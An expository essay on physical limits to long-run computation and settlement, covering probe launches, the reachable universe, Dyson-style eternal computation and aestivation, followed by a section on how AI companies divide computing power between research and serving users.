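Once computers used all the Sun's light, more power would have to come from other stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send machines to billions of galaxies. They wanted to show that even travel between galaxies needs few resources, which makes the old puzzle of why no aliens seem to have reached us harder to solve. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

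Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself from the rock. A 1980 design weighed 500 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg thought 30 grams might be enough, because an acorn weighing as little as one gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

The launch energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors made from Mercury. The builders would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, and turn half of that material into more collectors. Even if each batch took five years to put in place, Mercury would be gone after 31 years.

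Electromagnetic guns would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel only to stop. To stop 30 grams from 80 percent of light speed, a fusion rocket would need a starting mass of about 14 tonnes, and from 99 percent it would need more than a billion tonnes. Only antimatter would be a practical fuel at the higher speed.

| Launch speed, share of light speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time the swarm needs to power the launch |
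|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short compared with the journeys.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were the ones about rockets and dust. The fastest probes need 40 copies per galaxy because a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. The number of copies needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much coarse dust would raise it from 40 to hundreds of trillions. The estimate also assumes that a probe in flight has a cross-section of only one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe that thin would be 18 kilometres long even if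 it were solid uranium. A wider probe would hit more dust, though it could also carry a shield.

We have seen no sign of aliens, which is some evidence against the plan. Travelling at half the speed of light, a civilisation from any of about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if it had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps there were no such civilisations, or none wanted to come, but such journeys may also be much harder than they look.

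### Thirty-seven years against a hundred thousand

Even if launches take few resources, settlement can't keep up with exponential growth. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of the time since expansion began, so each doubling adds at least 26 percent to that time. After about four years, the volume can no longer double within a year. An expansion from the Sun would not yet have reached the nearest star, which is slightly more than four light years away.

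An economy that used all the Sun's power and doubled every year would need a second star after one year. After 37 years it would need the output of 10¹¹ Suns, roughly that of the whole galaxy. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year, which means only about 850 lie within 37 light years, the farthest settlers could travel in that time. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If settlers needed that long to bring all its stars into use, their power would double every 2,700 years on average.

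The next table uses the power levels that Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives for civilisations of different sizes.

| Step | Increase in power | Years needed at one doubling a year | Time light needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the whole Sun | 2 billion-fold | 31 | 8 minutes from the Sun to the Earth |
| From the Sun to the galaxy | 100 billion-fold | 37 | 100,000 years to cross the galaxy |
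| From the galaxy to every reachable galaxy | 1 billion-fold | 30 | 60 billion years to reach 90 percent of them |

The speed of light is thus a minor obstacle up to the scale of one star and an overwhelming one beyond it.

Settlers could delay the limit only briefly by turning matter into energy faster than stars do. If the economy's energy use started at the Sun's present output and doubled every year, it would exhaust the energy in the Sun's entire mass in 43 years.

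### Where the reachable universe ends

Cubic growth also stops eventually, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Astronomers attribute the acceleration to dark energy, whose nature nobody knows. The farthest distance that light leaving now can ever cover, measured on a map of where galaxies are today, is

**R = ∫ c dt / a(t)**

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the size of the universe relative to its present size, and the integral runs from now into the infinite future. If dark energy stays constant, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light will then cross half as much of the map in each 12 billion years as in the 12 billion before. As in Yudkowsky's doubling series, infinitely many steps add up to a finite total.

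Ord puts that total at 16.5 billion light years. A sphere with that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those that astronomers could in principle observe today. Armstrong and Sandberg's count is lower partly because they counted only bright galaxies and assumed travel slower than light.

Slower travel reduces the number sharply, because the volume depends on the cube of the speed. A civilisation limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would get 86 percent farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again, putting about six times as many galaxies within reach.

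About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but losing 1 percent of the reachable galaxies takes 50 million years. In about 150 billion years, the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around ours, will be cut off from everything else. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time.

### What one observer can collect

Settlers beyond a certain distance could build computers but never send the results home. Krauss and Starkman considered an observer who wants to collect as much energy as possible in one place. Machines travel outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation, and beam it back. The return trip uses up as much of the reachable distance as the outward trip, so the machines can usefully go only halfway to the farthest point they could reach, which limits the observer to an eighth of the reachable volume.

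Expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back and weakens it. Krauss and Starkman calculated that 1/64 of the energy inside the boundary would arrive, or

**E = Ω c⁵ / (128 G H)**

where Ω, about 0.3, is matter's share of the universe's total energy, G is the gravitational constant and H is the rate of expansion. This gives the 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules behind their limit on computing. The derivation lowers the density of matter as space expands but leaves out the matching growth in volume. Correcting this would roughly triple the energy, which adds just over two years to growth that doubles every 18 months.

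Their limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits assumes that the observer uses this energy at the lowest practical temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. At today's 3 kelvins, the same energy would process only about 10⁹⁰ bits, so almost all of the total depends on waiting for the universe to cool. Ćirković and Radujkov's *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* uses a similar calculation to find that the matter of a single star and its planets could process at most about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits.

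The 600-year limit on Moore's law corresponds to 400 doublings of 18 months each, the number needed to go from a single bit to 10¹²⁰. Some of those doublings have already happened. If the world's AI chips perform 10²³ operations per second and each operation erases ten bits, Moore's law could continue for about 440 more years before the total ran out. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would run out in about 210. Both figures are far too high because they assume all the energy is available immediately, when most of it would take billions of years to arrive.

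Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the computers where the matter is and sending back only their results. This avoids losing energy in transit, but each computer can work only until it loses contact. Together, the computers could process about a sixth of what the observer could process at home.

The same geometry limits conversation. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance R as a budget that both travel and messages use up. If settlers travel at a fraction v of light speed and then exchange n messages with home, one after another, the farthest they can settle is

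**Rₙ = vR / (1 + vn)**

Settlers travelling at nearly the speed of light could not send even one message home from seven-eighths of the final volume. We could exchange about 2,770 messages with the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group before the expansion separated us for good, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. Computers beyond R₁ would add to the universe's computing power, but they could not help a mind at home improve its own design. A mind with that aim might still want settlements there for their own sake.

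### If dark energy is weakening

All these limits depend on what dark energy does in the future, and recent measurements suggest that it may not be constant. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and often fit the data with

**w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)**

where a is again the relative size of the universe, equal to 1 today. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument that maps galaxies in three dimensions, reported stronger hints of change, according to Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025).

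The Dark Energy Survey, which studied exploding stars and the positions and shapes of galaxies, has since analysed all six years of its data. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines these data with DESI's map and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and finds w₀ of about −0.82 and wₐ of about −0.63. These values would mean that dark energy is now weakening. The survey's data alone differ from constant dark energy by only 2.2 standard deviations.

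Combining more data gives stronger results, but their strength depends on how astronomers calibrate the brightness of exploding stars. One recalibration reduced the difference from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 700 attempts, and physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review from June, calls the evidence "a dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery".

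Results since then point the same way. In November *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different telescope, although the check isn't fully independent because it also used DESI's map and the Dark Energy Survey's data on exploding stars. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced". In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical suggestion that the expansion was not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) describes this as a false alarm.

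The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that a permanent boundary exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. If the values from the full Dark Energy Survey are taken literally, the acceleration would end in roughly nine billion years, when distances between galaxy groups would be about 1.7 times as large as now. However, cosmologists chose the formula behind this estimate to describe the past, and it may not hold so far into the future. If dark energy did fade away, the integral for R would grow without limit, and settlers could eventually reach any galaxy.

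Exponential growth would still be impossible. In a universe where matter controls the expansion, the distance light covers on today's map grows with the cube root of time, so the number of galaxies within reach grows only in proportion to time. Each doubling would take as long as all the history before it. The supply of matter would have no limit, but it would grow even more slowly than the cubic growth of the early expansion.

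Other outcomes would lower the limit. Krauss and Starkman found that if dark energy grew stronger with time, much less computing would be possible in total, and it would be better to compute early because the lowest possible temperature would rise. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse, which would leave only a finite time for computing.

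### Races between settlers

Settlers might use the resources they reach for something other than computing. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a wave of colonies that send out small "seeds" to found new ones. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system ahead of the wave, so the first seed to land gets it. Colonies differ in how long they wait before launching seeds and how fast their seeds fly. The colonies at the front descend from those that moved fastest, whatever most settlers would have preferred.

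Suppose that a colony launches N seeds and that, on average, only one in A survives the trip. It then founds N/A new colonies. If this number were above one at the front, some colonies could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more seeds, and still grow in number while pulling ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. The process stops only when

**N / A = 1**

At that point, colonies at the front have put their resources into speed. Each may launch an enormous number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony.

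This applies only to colonies at the front. Those farther back stay longer at each star, and the model predicts large regions of unused resources behind them. Hanson expected the few who stayed behind to hurry after the others instead of starting slow projects such as harvesting all of a star's light. Abandoned stars are almost as bad for the supply of computing power as burnt ones, at least until somebody returns to use them.

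Armstrong and Sandberg replied that the model depends on short hops and many generations. If the first swarm sends probes directly to every galaxy, and each arrival sends probes to every star around it, only two or three generations separate the first settlers from the last. That leaves little time for selection to change the settlers' goals.

Sandberg later calculated how much a race would cost. If settlers make a share f of their mass into probes and turn the rest into energy for launching them, the speed is

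**v = c √(1 − f²)**

Using 73 percent of the mass as energy gets probes to 96 percent of light speed, and using 90 percent gets them to 99.5 percent. Extra energy soon adds very little speed, and dust and radiation also limit how fast probes can go. The mass of one solar system would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96 percent of light speed.

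Rushing toward a distant target can also mean arriving later. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A group with fewer resources first settles nearby stars, uses their energy for a faster launch, and arrives after 214 years. Sandberg concluded that settlers need not waste much of what they reach.

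The main exception is a race in which everyone has reached the maximum speed. Each extra probe then slightly improves its sender's chance of arriving first, so rivals could spend any amount of resources on them. An agreement to divide up the destinations would make these extra probes pointless. Hanson (2008) also thought the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. They would have to agree before they spread too far apart to enforce anything, but the reachable universe shrinks slowly enough to give them time. By Ord's figures, a million years of negotiation would lose them 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies.

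Enforcing the agreement would be harder. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that a dominant group might send "police probes" everywhere first, only to stop others from settling. That group would have to watch even very small groups, because anyone who controlled a billionth of a Dyson swarm could collect enough energy in about two hours to launch a 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light. Such a launch takes about 10²¹ joules, which is nine years of the world's present electricity supply.

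## Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, so if the universe kept cooling forever, a finite store of energy might power an infinite amount of computation. In 1979, Freeman Dyson worked out how this could happen while studying whether life could last forever in a universe that never stops expanding. He assumed that a mind depends on how its parts are arranged and could run on any material. This assumption matters because a mind that needed warmth and liquid water would eventually run out of energy.

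### Thinking more slowly and sleeping longer

Dyson supposed that a suitably redesigned mind could think the same thoughts at half the temperature and half the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, since halving every energy in a system makes everything in it happen half as fast. Each thought then takes half as much energy, and thoughts come half as often, so the mind uses a quarter of the power.

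The mind also has to get rid of its heat. Dyson showed that the maximum rate at which a given amount of matter can radiate heat at very low temperatures falls with the cube of the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore cuts the heat the mind produces to a quarter, but cuts the heat it can radiate to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, a mind that never stopped thinking would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate while its radiator keeps working. Each time the temperature halves, the share of time the mind spends awake also halves.

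Suppose that every waking period contains the same amount of thought, and that the mind halves its temperature before the next one. The totals are then

**energy: 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2**

**thought: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞**

| Waking period | Temperature | Thought | Energy used | Duration, including sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3rd | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 16 |
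| 11th | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 million |
| All periods | | infinite | 2 | infinite |

Each period lasts four times as long as the one before, because the mind thinks half as fast and is awake half as much.

Dyson's general version lets the temperature and the share of time awake both fall in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe. Then

**total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt**  and  **total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt**

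The first is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the second is finite if p is more than 1/3. The table shows the case where p is 1/2. Dyson chose 3/8, which makes total thought grow with the fourth root of time, so it doubles each time the universe becomes sixteen times as old. He estimated that a person produces about 10²³ bits of entropy in a second of thought. By that estimate, a society of ten billion people could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

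### A lowest temperature, and clocks that fail

The scheme works only if the universe keeps getting colder. By the late 1990s astronomers had evidence that its expansion was accelerating, and in 1999 Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this rules out eternal thought. If dark energy is constant, the faint radiation that fills an accelerating universe never gets colder than about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A refrigerator could keep a mind colder than that, but running it would use up whatever energy the mind saved. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. At Dyson's rate, Krauss and Starkman's 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would still give ten billion people about 4 × 10⁷⁹ years of thought.

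Krauss and Starkman also raised objections that would apply in any expanding universe. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and has to get rid of heat just as the mind does. The clock can also break, and nobody would be awake to repair it. Builders with a finite amount of matter could make the clock's expected life very long but not infinite.

Another objection is that even a reversible computer has to clear its limited memory from time to time, and each erasure leaves the system with less energy. A finite system has a lowest possible energy and can lose energy only a finite number of times before reaching it. Krauss and Starkman concluded that such a system could shuffle the same data forever but could not perform an infinite number of new computations.

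They also argued that one civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter thins out faster than its machines can gather it. Dyson's scheme needs only a finite store, so this limit is not a problem for it.

### Dust clouds and fading dark energy

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted the argument about the lowest energy for digital minds but not for analog ones. A digital memory stores information in separate states with a fixed energy gap between them. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the machine can no longer change state. Dyson's alternative was a cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces, an idea from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The cloud would spread out as it cooled, and the number of states available to each grain would grow with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so it would never run out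 of lower-energy states.

This answers the argument about the lowest energy but doesn't address the lowest temperature. Also, no one has designed a dust cloud that could think.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, argued that the lowest temperature is permanent only if dark energy is exactly constant. If w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is fixed at any value above −1, even −0.99, the expansion may still accelerate, but the temperature of the radiation falls in proportion to 1/t. Dyson's scheme needs it to fall faster than t^(−1/3), so an infinite amount of thought would again be possible. Weakening dark energy isn't always enough, because in some of the models they examined the temperature falls too slowly, for example as t^(−1/5).

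They also replied to the argument about the lowest energy. In their view, the size of the observable region sets the lowest energy available, so new, lower states keep appearing as that region grows. They called this argument speculative and doubted whether such a system would still count as finite.

The observations that hint at weakening dark energy therefore matter here too. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports another hint from a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars. However, none of these observations can show how dark energy will behave forever.

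If dark energy disappeared altogether, there might be another source of energy. In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik considered a universe that expands at slightly different rates in different directions. Light travelling in the faster-expanding directions cools more, and a machine could run on the temperature difference. They found that even a very small difference could power an infinite amount of computation if the machine's efficiency did not fall too quickly. Constant dark energy (a positive cosmological constant) would smooth out the differences too soon.

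### Infinite thought before a final collapse

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that infinite computation could happen in a collapsing universe. In his Omega Point theory, minds would think faster and faster as the end approached and fit infinitely many thoughts into the finite time left, just as infinitely many doublings fit into Yudkowsky's four years.

Dyson had considered a collapsing universe in 1979 and rejected it, because a mind whose temperature rose fast enough to allow infinitely many thoughts would need infinite energy. Tipler answered that the collapse itself would supply the energy. If the universe shrank faster in some directions than in others, it would develop temperature differences that grew without limit.

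*The Beginning and the End* (2013) points out that the theory needs a universe that stops expanding and collapses, whereas ours is expanding faster and faster. Even a collapse of the kind Schilling mentions would not be enough by itself, because it would have to be uneven in the right way and minds would have to survive temperatures that no known material can withstand.

### Sleeping for a trillion years

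Even if the total must be finite, waiting could make it much larger. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that advanced civilisations might settle a large region of space, stop almost all activity, and wait for the universe to cool. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offered it as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

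The temperature of the radiation that fills space will halve each time distances double. After roughly a hundred halvings, a little over a trillion years from now, it will reach the lowest temperature, and each joule will be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. The energy in the Earth's mass would then be enough for about a hundred times as many erasures as the energy in the whole observable universe is now. If there were no lowest temperature, the sleepers would always gain by waiting longer and would never have a reason to wake up.

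The full factor of 10³⁰ is out of reach in practice, because a computer warms itself as it runs. Sandberg and colleagues imagined a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, about 160 million light years in radius. Even running on one watt, it would be at 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvins, ten billion billion times the lowest temperature. If it used its energy 10,000 times more slowly, it would be ten times colder and could erase ten times as many bits in total.

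The next table assumes that this computer can use about 2 × 10⁶² joules, roughly the energy in the mass of a supercluster's stars. At today's temperature of 3 kelvins, that much energy would erase about 6 × 10⁸⁴ bits.

| Temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 6 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 2 × 10⁹³ |
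| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

(The paper prints 10⁸⁰ for the first case, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

Sandberg and colleagues considered 10⁻⁸ kelvins the more realistic target. Below that temperature, quantum effects cause most of the errors in stored bits, so further cooling does little to prevent them. At about 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, the heat from a single erasure would take 10¹⁷ years to escape. Protons may also decay. Experiments show only that they last at least about 10³⁴ years. If they don't last much longer than that, only the first row of the table is possible, and waiting would multiply the total by about 400,000, compared with 300 million at 10⁻⁸ kelvins.

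The sleepers would have to agree to wait, and they would have to leave machines on guard against anyone who didn't. They could let the stars burn, because a star like the Sun radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime. Collisions between galaxies waste more, since they throw gas, stars and dark matter into empty space. Moving a galaxy out of the way within a billion years would release about as much light as 500 trillion Suns. We see nothing like that, which is some evidence against nearby sleepers who want to save dark matter, but not against those who care only about ordinary matter.

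### Erasing bits without heating the sky

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that civilizations do not yet need to go dormant and wait for the universe to cool. The entropy from erasing a bit can go into any system that has less entropy than its energy allows. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the radiation that fills space. The difference between the most entropy a system could have and the entropy it has is called its negentropy. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

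An ideal engine can draw work from heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one and use it to erase bits, whose entropy ends up in the cold object. This can go on until both objects are at the same temperature. No heat escapes into space, so the engine can erase as many bits today as it could in a trillion years. The universe is full of such temperature differences, and every shining star wastes them. Bennett and colleagues concluded that a civilisation has good reason to take control of matter early and start computing at once.

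Waiting begins to matter only when all the matter within reach is at a single temperature. The civilisation then has to use the difference between its warm matter and the cold sky. If the matter has heat capacity C (the energy that warms it by one kelvin) and is x times as hot as the sky, it can pay for

**N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (x − 1 − ln x)**

erasures. For matter at 300 kelvins, the last factor is about 94 under today's sky and 3 × 10¹⁰ under a sky at 10⁻⁸ kelvins. A civilisation that cooled its matter to 3 kelvins today and then followed the sky's temperature down would gain almost nothing more, because each small drop leaves too little difference to use. One that waited would perform about 300 million times as many erasures.

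Even then it could put off waiting by building insulated containers, trapping some of the sky's radiation inside, and using that as the cold object. It could keep doing this until it ran out of matter for containers.

Bennett and colleagues also disputed the claim that cooling a computer always wastes energy. When the computer warms up again, an ideal refrigerator can return the work it used for cooling. Heat-induced errors are therefore a reason to cool the computer, rather than wait for the universe to cool.

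The objection removes the reason to sleep now but leaves most of the benefit of a cold universe. In an ideal machine, erasing a bit today by using up negentropy reduces the number of bits that can be erased later by exactly one, whereas erasing it by sending heat into today's sky reduces that number by up to 10³⁰, because the same energy could have erased that many bits later. Civilisations that can keep their heat from escaping would therefore lose little by starting early, but those with leaky machines would lose a great deal. In both cases, most of the erasures would come at the end. Bennett and colleagues doubted whether even this late benefit would survive in a more realistic model, which would have to include imperfect insulation and the shrinking number of photons that could carry heat away.

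Waiting for a colder sky may be unnecessary. Sandberg and colleagues noted that the largest black holes are already far colder than the sky. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvins. If engineers could send waste heat into it efficiently, each joule would be enough for about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many erasures as under today's sky.

All these schemes increase the total amount of computation by making it slower. At 10⁻⁸ kelvins, the computer that fills a supercluster would erase about 10⁴¹ bits per second, about a millionth of what a swarm around the Sun could erase at 300 kelvins. A mind that slowed down along with its computer would not notice the difference, but it would fall behind any rival that kept computing at full speed, so waiting would not help in a runaway.

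## How AI companies divide computing power between research and users

Whoever owns a supply of computing power, whether a data center or a swarm of computers around a star, has to decide how much of it to use for redesign work, which makes the rest more productive. AI companies already do this work on a large scale, using chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, and some have published or leaked enough figures to show how they decide.

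AI companies use computing power for inference, which means running finished models for users, and for research and development (R&D). R&D covers experiments, producing training data, and training itself.

### Most research computing goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI split its computing spending in 2024, using financial documents sent to investors and seen by journalists. OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research, one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would make the full research cost $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion, about 74 percent of OpenAI's computing spending.

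Only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D money paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced. The most expensive of these runs was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Middle values give a cost of about $400 million, so the R&D budget could have paid for a dozen such runs. The rest of the budget went to testing ideas at smaller scales, generating data, and training models that nobody outside the company used.

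These figures include forecasts for the last months of 2024. They also leave out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so users' share was somewhat larger than the remaining quarter.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than long training runs do.

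| | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share of the two | Final training runs, share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about the same | about half | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 23% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12% |

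(The last column covers slightly different periods for the two Chinese companies.)

The 2025 figure for OpenAI's R&D is a projection that Epoch AI quoted that year, and it is consistent with later evidence. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly three times its 2025 budget. Half of that 2025 budget would be about $8 billion. The 2025 figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls its breakdown somewhat speculative.

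Better figures for Anthropic became available in October 2026, when it published a prospectus for selling shares. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The share of OpenAI's computing used for research fell as its products grew, but Anthropic's seems to have held steady or risen even as its customers multiplied. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

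Frontier research still uses a minority of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI guesses that the main AI laboratories of Google and Meta had another 15 percent. If all five used between half and two-thirds of their computing power for R&D, this research took roughly a quarter of the world total. The rest went to serving users, recommending videos and products, and running cloud customers' workloads.

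### When research pays for itself

Suppose that a company spends a share s of its computing power on research for a time T, and that the result makes the whole pool more productive by a fraction g. The research costs s × T, measured in years of the pool's full output. Afterwards the pool delivers an extra g every year, so the company has its computing back after

**payback time = s × T / g**

If a tenth of the pool working for a year doubles the productivity of the whole, the productivity gain g is 1, and it takes a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to recover the computing power used. If the same effort yields a 10 percent gain, recovery takes a year, and if it yields a 1 percent gain, recovery takes ten years.

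This works only if the gain reaches the whole pool. A more efficient program can reach it within days, but a better chip design spreads only as new chips replace old ones.

The rule also assumes that the pool doesn't grow for other reasons. When companies add chips quickly, research becomes more attractive because an improvement made now also applies to chips that arrive later. If the pool grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently has, the 1 percent gain takes about two years instead of ten to save as much computing power as the research used. Small improvements lose this advantage once the supply of chips levels off.

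If a program already does 99 percent as much with each operation as the best possible program could, no amount of research can improve it by much more than 1 percent. Design also gets harder, as Hanson points out, so the last improvements will probably need more work than the first. Redesign therefore deserves a lot of computing power while it can still double a program's efficiency, but very little after that.

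### Impatience

A payback time of ten years may be fine for an owner who expects to use the pool for centuries and useless for one who needs results this year. To see how much this matters, suppose that efficiency grows at a rate a√s, where s is again the share that goes to research and a is the growth rate if the whole pool did nothing else. The square root means that four times as much research gives only twice the growth, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If the owner values computation less the later it comes, at a discount rate of r a year, the total value of what is left for other uses is

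**V = (1 − s) / (r − a√s)**

The share that makes V largest satisfies

**√s = q − √(q² − 1)**, where **q = r / a**

| Yearly efficiency gain if the whole pool did research | Best research share, discounting 10% a year | Best research share, discounting 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 39% | 6% |
| 5% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Doubling the owner's impatience cuts the research share by a factor of four or more. The share falls much faster than the gains, so redesign would shrink to almost nothing well before improvement stopped.

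If a is larger than r, the formula has no sensible answer, because waiting longer always gives the owner more to use later. An owner who cared only about the total would never stop investing. AI companies are in this position now. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 every year, far above any ordinary discount rate. By this calculation, the companies should serve no customers at all.

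Serving users can increase the computing power available for research, because companies can spend the revenue on more of it. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If no more than a third of that computing served customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least six dollars on average. Anthropic has already promised its suppliers far more than it earns. Forlini puts these commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Downing puts them at about $800 billion.

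A civilisation that already used all of its star's light would have no such reason to sell computing power, because it would have nobody to buy more from. It would face the simple trade-off shown in the table.

### Rivalry

Two hypothetical companies start with equal computing power. The first spends half of it on research and doubles its efficiency every year. The second spends a tenth and, by the square-root rule, becomes 1.36 times as efficient each year. At first the second company can serve nearly twice as many users, but after about eighteen months the first can serve more, even with half of its chips still used for research. If the first company's research improved efficiency by only 1 percent a year, it would need more than a century to catch up, and the second company would probably have won long before then.

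When gains are as large as today's, competition pushes companies towards research. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a 2026 interview that the company reserves a minimum amount of computing power for developing models, even when that makes customers harder to serve. According to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a digest of the interview, Rao also said that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more if its own employees stopped using its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

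Competition can also push the other way, because a company that might lose its customers next month values immediate results far more than later ones. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and that market pressure probably kept it from taking the time for a larger one.

Imitation also weakens the case for research. If nine-tenths of R&D money is spent finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can avoid most of that spending. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's relatively high spending on final training runs is consistent with imitation reducing its research costs, but Z.ai's spending isn't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to tell. In any case, a company gets only part of the benefit of an invention that others can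 copy, so each has a reason to do less research than would be best for them all if they shared the results.

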